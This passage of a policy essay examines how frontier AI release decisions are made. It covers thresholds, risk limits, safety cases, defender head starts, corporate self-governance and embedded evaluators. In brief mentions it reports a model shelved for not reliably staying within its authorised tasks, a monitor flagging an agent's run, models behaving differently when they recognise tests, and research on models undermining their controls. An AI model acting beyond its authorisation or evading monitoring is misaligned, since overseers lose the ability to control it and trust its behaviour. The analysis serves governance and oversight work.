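De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, applies similar standards to the review of new models under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026. She accepts that the government may reasonably examine powerful models before release, but asks whether it does so through a governance process or a "reservation of discretion". A governance process has published thresholds, time limits, clear outcomes and someone accountable for them, whereas discretion depends on relationships and,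 too often, on politics.

She proposes that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions.

| Question | What De Mooy wants the answer to include |
|---|---|
| What makes a model subject to review? | Unclassified categories of capability, the standard of evidence and the procedure for deciding |
| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | A maximum period, followed by release unless the government invokes a defined legal power |
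| Who gets access, and by what criteria? | Published conditions of eligibility |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | Written reasons, a way out of the restriction and an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn, and when? | Yearly figures, reports to Congress and prompt notice of any restriction |

She also wants every review to end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to gather evidence, or restriction under a named law. This would stop officials from holding a model indefinitely without deciding. If they failed to report on their work, the question would eventually return to Congress. In August 2026 roughly 100 organisations had access to restricted models, and because the government had not published how it chose them, the selection was discretionary by De Mooy's test.

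Her rule that a model may be deployed if the review deadline passes without a decision protects developers from officials who delay. The rule is riskier when reviewers have found signs of a danger they cannot yet confirm, especially if the developer intends to publish the weights. Requiring explicit approval would be safer for an irreversible release.

The appeal she describes is also open only to the developer. A hospital that the government leaves off the list could learn the criteria but would have no right to challenge its exclusion. People who think a release puts them in danger would have no right to challenge the release either. The five questions are therefore a good test for arbitrary power, but a government could answer them all and still adopt a criterion that the people affected have no reason to accept.

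### Emergencies, secrets and expertise

A government that learns that a model can shut down hospital equipment cannot hold public hearings before it acts. Buchanan and Keohane allow that, in extraordinary circumstances, an institution may be legitimate despite failing one or two of their tests. This requires that there be no workable alternative, that the situation without the institution be bad enough, and that there be reason to think the institution can and will correct its faults. A law could meet these conditions by specifying in advance who may act in an emergency and for how many days, and by requiring a full explanation afterwards.

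An emergency exception works less well if emergencies are common. If a developer finishes a new model every three months and each one triggers a month of emergency rule, the exception applies for a third of the year. A later review also helps only if someone can still reverse the decision. Emergency powers are therefore easier to justify for delaying a release than for rushing one, because officials can lift a mistaken restriction but cannot recall weights that a developer published because defenders supposedly needed them at once.

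National security may require secrecy, since a detailed account of what a model can do might help attackers. De Mooy replies that export controls have handled this for decades. The government published the strength of encryption, in bits, that required a licence and kept its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish the kinds of capability that lead to a review, and the length and result of each review, without revealing its tests. Buchanan and Keohane also accept that openness can do harm, for instance when negotiators take extreme positions for an audience, but they would put the burden of proof on those who want secrecy.

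Sometimes, though, officials cannot publish the reason for a decision without revealing what they need to keep secret. A notice that they had restricted a model because it finds flaws in a certain brand of insulin pump would tell attackers where to look. A judge or legislator with security clearance could examine such a case, and the public could learn that this person exists and how often she disagrees with the agency. But the public could not judge whether the agency was right in that case, so such decisions only partly meet Lazar's publicity requirement.

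People do not need to run the tests to judge a release, which answers the remaining objection that most of them know too little about AI. Engineers can estimate how much a model would help an attacker, while patients, nurses and taxpayers can discuss how much extra risk a new treatment is worth. Lazar asks only that reasonably competent people be able to tell whether those in charge have the right to decide. Buchanan and Keohane add that independent groups can each study part of the problem and explain it to others, so nobody has to do this alone.

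Technical and moral judgements are hard to separate, which weakens this reply. When Anthropic's staff relied partly on their own impressions to assess Mythos, they also had to decide how much doubt to tolerate, and a citizen who saw only their conclusion would have missed that choice. Independent experts could point it out, but Newman and colleagues note that developers provide nearly all the money for the industry's joint safety initiatives. Outside experts also need developers' permission to study an unreleased model, so the people best able to correct a company may depend on it for access.

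## What deployment criteria measure

A deployment criterion compares a measurement or estimate with a chosen limit. Experts can check the measurement, but choosing the limit means deciding which harms matter and how much harm other people must accept. Current and proposed criteria measure different things, from the computing that went into a model to the lives it might save, so two criteria can give opposite verdicts on the same release.

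### Training compute

The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a possible "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. In the United States, a 2023 executive order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and required developers to notify the government and share safety test results, but President Trump later revoked it. The 20,000-chip data centre in the earlier example would pass the European threshold in about two weeks and the American one in about 145 days.

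A developer can forecast a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody can test the model yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore recommends using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but not to decide on a release, because it is only a rough guide to what a model can do and an even rougher one to the harm it may cause. A small model trained on virus research could be more dangerous than a large one trained on novels. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so no compute threshold could separate the public version from the one without cyber safeguards.

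Even setting the threshold for a first filter involves a moral choice, because a low threshold burdens the makers of harmless models with tests and paperwork, while a high one lets some dangerous models through unchecked.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reproduces the definitions for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes the obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new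 kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before deployment, and for a Critical model even during development.

The evidence about a model's capabilities comes mostly from tests. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on one in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI then began to plan as if every new model could reach the "High" level of cybersecurity risk. Someone still has to judge what a score on practice systems implies about a model's ability to break into real ones.

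OpenAI faced that problem with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. On 7 August it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules while it continued testing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical, the first it had placed at that level. OpenAI treated doubt as a reason for caution, which seems right when tests are better at finding a capability than at ruling one out.

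A Critical rating determined which safeguards OpenAI needed for Astra, but it did not stop the release. In 2025, the company had not yet specified those safeguards. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. OpenAI was therefore still deciding which safeguards to require when it already had a model that might need them.

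Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. The company found the CB-1 threshold hard to assess for Mythos. An older version of the policy, which METR quotes, had similar levels that also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Its upper level concerned substantial help for a state programme with moderate resources and expert staff, rather than for people with basic training. This distinction affects the choice of safeguards, since a filter that stops a student may not stop a team of professionals.

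Capability thresholds leave out how likely the harm is, which also depends on how many people want to cause it, whether they can get the model, and how well their targets defend themselves. A model that can attack a brand of insulin pump is much less dangerous once every hospital has replaced the pump. Koessler and colleagues point out that ignoring these factors can make a threshold too strict. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds work poorly for some harms, such as discrimination, because testing what a model can do may not reveal them.

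A developer makes a value judgement when it chooses which harms get a threshold. Of the 12 company policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine had capability thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Most of these policies do not mention harms such as a biased model wrongly rejecting a job applicant. Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" require a further judgement because they leave open how much help for an attacker is too much.

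### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold limits the harm itself, through its probability and its size. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm:

**Expected harm = probability of the harm × size of the harm**

A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people has an expected harm of five deaths a year. If a model could cause several kinds of disaster, an analyst adds up their expected harms.

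Five separate fatal accidents a year have the same expected harm as that one rare attack, but many people would consider the attack worse. Regulators can reflect this by setting stricter limits for larger disasters. Under a Dutch nuclear rule, an accident that kills 100 people must be 100 times less likely than one that kills 10. For the expected harm to be equal, it would only need to be 10 times less likely.

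Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between limits like these, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

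Koessler and colleagues found that the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. Some of this 100,000-fold difference may reflect how useful or avoidable each activity is, but it also means that an AI regulator cannot simply copy a limit from another industry or country.

The total risk allowed also depends on how a regulator divides it into limits. American rocket launches once had three separate limits, for debris, toxic gas and blast, each of 30 in a million. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, which kept the total about the same. If an AI developer had a separate, equal limit for each of 30 harms, the total risk could reach 30 times any one limit. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies' safety frameworks often do not explain how to add risks together.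 The period a limit covers matters as well, because a limit on harm within 12 months would miss a weapon that takes three years to build.

Few AI disasters have happened, so the probabilities come from models and expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a biological attack into stages, from the first idea to the release of the weapon, and asking different experts about each one. Suppose an attack has five stages and the experts give each a 10% chance of success, assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is then 1 in 100,000. If the true figure for each stage is 20%, the chance is 32 times as high, or about 1 in 3,000. Using separate experts makes it harder for a company to get the overall estimate it wants, but it does not help if all the experts underestimate the risk.

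### Using a risk limit to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of threshold. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build a risk model, which traces how a capability could lead to harm, and use it to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit. Testers check whether an AI system has reached that level, since they can measure capabilities much more reliably than risks.

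Suppose the limit is an added 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people, and analysts believe four groups a year would use the model to attempt one. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 40,000. Experts judge which laboratory skills would give that much help, and those skills become the capability threshold. If a filter would stop nine in ten groups, the model may raise the chance of success for each group that gets through by up to 1 in 4,000. The developer could therefore deploy a more capable model as long as the filter stays in place.

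This method can hold cyber and biological capabilities to the same level of risk, which companies cannot be sure of doing when they set each threshold by intuition. It also sets the acceptable risk before anyone knows the result for a particular model. This matters because a company with a finished product has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

But the number of groups is a guess. If there are 40 instead of four, the threshold allows ten times too much risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. Exceeding a risk limit could lead to further tests, or to notifying the company's board or a regulator that can veto the release.

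Regulators are arguably the most legitimate actors to set limits on risk, because the company earns the revenue from a release while strangers bear much of the possible harm. A company therefore has an incentive to accept more risk than society would want. Setting a limit also involves deciding how much to spend on saving a life and how much to care about future generations, and companies already make these decisions implicitly whenever they release a model. The incentive argument is weaker when a government also stands to gain from a release, for instance if it wants the model for its own hackers.

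### Adequate safeguards

A criterion can require enough protection against a danger instead of limiting the danger itself. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the protections change with the stage. Researchers keep a model in an isolated environment, the company tests and closely monitors it before and during internal use, and further safeguards against misuse apply when outsiders get access. Safeguards that are adequate for research can therefore be inadequate for release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, reportedly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks.

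Testers can measure how many dangerous requests a filter misses, how long skilled attackers need to get past it and how quickly staff notice a breach. These results are hard to combine. If three layers of protection each miss 10% of attacks, 0.1% of attacks get past all three if their failures are independent, but 10% do if every layer misses the same attacks. That is why Anthropic paid people to look for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 instead of only testing each filter separately. Ziosi and colleagues warn that many AI safeguards are too new to have a record of working in real conditions.

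Better protection has drawbacks. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A stricter filter also blocks more biologists and security researchers along with the attackers. To call a safeguard adequate, someone has to decide how many useful answers to give up to stop one dangerous one. That decision also depends on whether the developer publishes the weights.

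### Added risk

A developer may argue that releasing a dangerous model does little harm if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. On this view, the criterion should be marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to an existing baseline. Researchers can estimate part of it with an uplift trial, but the result depends on which tools the comparison group is allowed to use. Suppose 10% of novices complete a laboratory task with 2021 tools, 25% with a rival's current model and 30% with the new model. The new model then adds 20 percentage points over the 2021 tools but five over the rival's model.

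Companies have chosen different baselines. METR's comparison shows that OpenAI measures the biological help a model gives novices against the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. Other companies compare a new model with their own previous one or with a competitor's.

A baseline that moves with each release can hide a large increase in danger, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. Suppose the yearly chance of a major cyberattack is 1%, and a rule lets each new model add at most 0.3 percentage points to the current chance. Ten models that each add 0.25 points would all pass, and the chance would rise to 3.5%. If the rule instead limited the total increase since the start to 0.3 points, the second model would fail.

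A fixed baseline such as 2021 has the opposite fault. Over time, it may lead a developer to withhold a skill that anyone can get by downloading a rival's model, which deprives honest users of it and protects few people. If developers published the increase in danger alongside each comparison, outsiders could at least notice the drift.

Koessler and colleagues also warn that if companies count models that rivals are expected to release in the baseline, each could behave recklessly because it assumes the others will. They insist on measuring the increase in risk in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from sharks. The moral question in choosing a baseline is how far the danger that others create excuses a company for adding to it.

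### Benefit weighed against harm

Unlike the criteria so far, a net-benefit rule requires counting a release's benefits. It permits a release if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. Suppose a model would help researchers develop medicines that save 400 lives a year, but would also add a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year, so the rule permits the release, with an expected gain of 300 lives a year. A fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 on the added yearly chance of such an epidemic would forbid it.

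Now suppose the estimate of the probability is wrong by a factor of ten.

| Added yearly chance of the epidemic | Expected deaths a year | Expected net gain in lives | Net-benefit rule | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 390 | Release | Release |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 300 | Release | Withhold |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | −600 | Withhold | Withhold |

The net-benefit rule also forbids the release if the chance is ten times higher, and the fixed limit also permits it if the chance is ten times lower. The rules conflict when the chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 250. At 1 in 250, expected deaths equal the lives saved. Experts' estimates for a kind of disaster that has never happened could easily differ by more than the width of that range.

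Under the net-benefit rule, a life saved by a medicine makes up for a life lost in an epidemic, although they belong to different people. The rule also treats a rare disaster as no worse than a steady loss with the same average. The fixed limit avoids both problems, but it would forbid the release even if the medicines saved 10,000 people a year. A regulator can partly address this by setting a looser limit for technologies with greater benefits.

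Suppose a safety filter cuts the chance of the epidemic to a tenth of its original level but also blocks a quarter of the medical benefit. On the middle estimate, the model has an expected gain of 290 lives with the filter and 300 without it. A strict net-benefit rule would therefore rule out the filter, while the fixed limit would require it.

Climate planners use robust decision making to find an option that does reasonably well across many possible futures. Under the three estimates in the table, the filtered model would save a net 299, 290 or 200 lives a year. The unfiltered model would save a net 390 or 300 under the first two estimates, but under the third it would cause a net loss of 600. Someone who does not know which estimate is right has a good reason to choose the filtered model, which would save 10 fewer lives a year under the middle estimate but avoid the net loss under the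 third.

Benefits are also hard to measure. Maritime regulators looked at aviation to calculate how much benefit should justify the risk of one death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because a scientific discovery can be worth far more to society than anyone pays for it. Developers also have as much reason to exaggerate benefits as to understate risks. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for decisions with high uncertainty and harms that nobody can quantify.

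### Safety cases and the EU code

A developer needs to connect test results with the claim that a release is acceptable. A safety case does this with a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport turned to safety cases after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s. Until then, companies had mostly followed fixed design rules, which critics thought did not make them examine the safety of the whole system.

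A safety case has four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", the scope sets the conditions of use, the arguments give the reasons the system meets the objective, and the evidence supports the arguments. The developer must make the case, and reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer has done so.

Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case for a model that anyone with an online account can use. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such an event, and the evidence includes test results, expert opinions and reports from outside testers. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts that people use with the model. After further improvement, the developer would have to write a new case.

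In a safety case, the developer must also justify the criterion. A developer could show that a model is below every threshold in its own policy, but it would still have to explain why that makes the model safe enough. This is an advantage over a checklist because a reviewer can see which assumption the argument depends on and challenge it.

A well-organised safety case can create false confidence. Testing could not directly confirm the figure in the example, because showing such a low rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 million years of operation without a disaster. Engineers in older industries can estimate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of parts such as valves and pumps, but AI developers have little comparable data. A safety case also cannot rule out a danger that nobody thought of.

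Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all begun to use safety cases or similar arguments for some risks. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. A developer cannot argue that a model lacks an ability if the model has it, as Astra does. The developer must then argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not misuse its abilities, and nobody yet knows how to prove either reliably.

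Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on capabilities and, optionally, other measures such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must leave a safety margin for changes after the assessment, abilities that testers failed to draw out, and safeguards that people get around.

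A company might consider a cyber model unacceptable if it can break into 80% of a set of practice systems. If the company expects better tools to add 10 percentage points after release, and suspects that its testers missed another five, it should treat a test score of 65% as the limit. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, hold back the model or withdraw it. It must also give its reasons for releasing a model.

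Ziosi and colleagues found that company policies often lack such margins. Under the code, each company also defines its own tiers, as OpenAI has done in its *Frontier Governance Framework* for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two companies could therefore both comply with the code while accepting different amounts of risk.

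### A head start for defenders

Most of these criteria treat a release as a single event, although the order in which people get a capability can matter as much as whether they get it. Under Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used Mythos to find and repair 271 security flaws before the public had access to it. That was about ten times as many as Mozilla had found with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

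OpenAI has a similar arrangement for Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said at launch that it would widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models how long a head start defenders should get. A developer first chooses when attackers will get its new model. Defenders and attackers then race in weekly rounds over one or more software flaws. Defenders must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a repair. Users take about nine weeks to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw, or work it out from the repair once it has shipped, and build an attack.

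Each attempt at a step succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model. With Mythos, an attacker has a 31% chance per week of finding a flaw and, after that, a 26% chance per week of building an attack. A step with a 26% chance takes about four weeks on average, because 1 divided by 0.26 is 3.8. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, and leaving out attacks that start from a shipped repair, gives these average times:

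| Model each side has | Attack is ready | Repair is shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only defenders have Mythos | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving Mythos, the better model, to both attackers and defenders speeds up the attack more than the repair. Defenders gain an advantage only if they get the model before attackers do. Withholding it from everyone would not help defenders either, because both sides would still have Opus 4.6.

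In the main calculation, which assumes two software flaws, the best head start for Mythos is 24 weeks (168 days). Defenders then lose about a quarter less than they would with an immediate public release. By comparison, software researchers usually give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it.

The evidence supports some head start more strongly than it supports 168 days specifically. Landolt and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to play five kinds of security expert and estimate the weekly probabilities from test results, rather than measuring them directly. When they varied the estimates to reflect the experts' disagreement, a head start was still best in 80% to 95% of trials, depending on the models compared. But GPT-5.1 played all five experts, so their estimates may share mistakes that this check could not reveal.

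The best length for the head start depends on assumed values that nobody could measure. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start is 12 weeks. It also shrinks as waiting becomes more expensive for the developer. Landolt and colleagues picked a cost from the range in which neither immediate release nor the longest possible delay is best. A developer that considers only its own cost of waiting may choose a shorter head start than society needs.

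The model also assumes that attackers have no access during the defenders' head start. A stolen password or a rival's release would end the advantage early. The model leaves out safeguards such as Fable 5's filters, which let the public use Fable 5 for harmless purposes without ending the defenders' advantage, to the extent that the filters worked.

### Fairness to those left out

*The Oracle's Gambit* treats all defenders as one player, so it cannot show which defenders gain from a head start and which lose. Firefox users benefit from Mozilla's access without having access themselves. A hospital that wrote its own patient database does not benefit, because no company on the list will examine that software.

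A head start can make some outsiders less safe for a while. When a company on the list releases a repair, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not installed the update. In the two-flaw version of the game, attackers use this method up to 54% of the time when users install repairs slowly. They almost never use it when users install repairs within about two weeks, but a small clinic without technical staff may take months.

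An access criterion therefore has to measure more than the size of an organisation. Suppose one place is left on the access list. A cloud company could use the model to lower the yearly chance of a data theft by 0.1 percentage points for each of its 10 million customers, which would spare 10,000 people on average. A hospital has no security team, so the model could lower the chance by 4 percentage points for each of its 200,000 patients, which would spare 8,000. The cloud company would protect more people, but each patient would gain 40 times as much as each customer. In cases like this, a rule that always picks the larger total would exclude the people with the most to gain.

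The company or government that draws up the list can reduce this conflict without giving everyone the model. A selected security firm could examine the hospital's software on its behalf. Companies on the list could warn small users before releasing a fix that reveals a serious flaw, and help them install it. The developer could also forbid early users from looking for flaws in a competitor's product for commercial gain. With these duties in place, early access would also benefit the people left off the list.

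## The case for and against leaving the decision to companies

Someone has to choose the limit in a deployment criterion and judge whether a model stays within it. In the United States the developer usually does both. The argument for leaving it that way has four premises:

1. The developer knows the model best.
2. It can act fastest.
3. It owns the model.
4. It answers for the harm the model does.

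The developer should decide whether to release the model. For this to work, the company only has to be better placed to decide than anyone else, such as an official who knows little about AI or favours his friends.

### Knowledge, speed, ownership and blame

The developer has the most data about its model, but it can misread that data. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the argument relied on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests.

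Anthropic's August report raised a different problem. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public version of the report with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. A developer that knows more than everyone else can choose how much of its doubt to share, so its knowledge is a better reason to make it hand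 over its data than to let it judge alone.

Speed matters most when something goes wrong. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. No government agency could have done that from outside. But a company rarely has to release a model within hours, so the need for speed only supports letting it stop or withdraw a model without permission.

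Ownership gives companies a similarly limited right to decide. A quarry owner may refuse to sell her dynamite, but the law decides who may buy it. Owners also expect a return. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Dario Amodei's worries about AI are genuine but come second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing.

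The premise about harm is the weakest, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, so the release is profitable. Victims would also have to prove that the model contributed to the damage, and compensation cannot bring back people who died.

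Taken together, the premises justify a company's power to refuse or withdraw a model much better than its power to release one.

### How a company decides now

A large developer usually starts with a safety framework, a document that sets its own thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. Testers evaluate the new model, and staff write up the results and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Senior people then approve or reject the release. According to Pistillo and colleagues, these decision-makers include chief executives, chief scientists, "responsible scaling officers" and safety committees. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, is also one of its founders. At OpenAI, a Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight.

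This procedure forces people to give reasons and makes it somebody's job to say no. But the company can rewrite the framework, and competition gives it a motive to do so.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). For example, if a rival were one month behind, Anthropic could now continue development despite inadequate safeguards, which the old policy prohibited.

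There is a reasonable case for the change, since a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. The new policy also relies on risk reports, which METR could check.

The new rule requires least of Anthropic when the race is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to skimp on safety. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have the lead that would oblige it to pause. He has since promised that the company will stop if it can no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Amodei would know when that was the case.

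OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence for leaving the decision to companies. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026 because it did not keep to its authorised tasks reliably enough. No law required this, and a company that cared only about next quarter's revenue might have released the model with a warning.

However, a model that goes beyond its instructions is also a bad product. It could delete a customer's files as easily as attack a stranger's server, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back as well as a public one. The decision also came after a summer of embarrassing incidents, when another one would have been especially damaging. A harder test would be a model that serves every paying customer well and also helps a few criminals. One shelved release shows that a company can hold back, but it is not enough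 to predict when the company will do so again.

### The White House accord

The day after that report, Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from getting into other people's systems in unintended ways.
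2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The layers resemble a bank's risk management and would improve a company that had no such system. But they are all voluntary, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

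The accord also contains no shared criterion for release. Suppose two signatories each have a model that can break into 60% of a set of practice networks, and one releases its model to everyone while the other withholds it. Both can comply with the accord, provided that their controls work as intended, their auditors confirm this and their boards get the reports. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own rule without assessing whether the rule was good.

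The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, so a common criterion could still emerge. They also accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed a voluntary document from the White House and leading companies as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

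### What embedded evaluators get to see

The accord's outside evaluator could be someone who tests a finished model for a week, whereas an embedded evaluator works inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the finished model is not enough:

- Some of the worst dangers arise while the company's own staff are using a model, long before release.
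- The risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model.
- A model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

In September, Anthropic promised independent evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive this access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six members received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly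 whether it thinks a removal was justified.

So far only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. However, a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company under review.

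OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and Transluce will review the company's alignment tests.

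| Evaluator | Team | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | No access to customer data, privileged material or some technical details |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Only agreed questions, models and periods; OpenAI selects the employees they may interview |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks | A handful of models; no published results on models that only OpenAI uses |

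These terms fall short of what Altman pledged. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but thinks the company may be retreating to the weaker promise it made in the accord. He also quotes a condition that Apollo may publish important information its team learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently.

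The evaluators won the right to describe these limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the conditions of its work as essential. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused and will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee. But that committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the public still has to rely on people connected with the company to act on anything OpenAI removes.

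In an earlier project, METR spent about 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Pistillo and colleagues add that a plan to verify how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety was dropped midway through the project.

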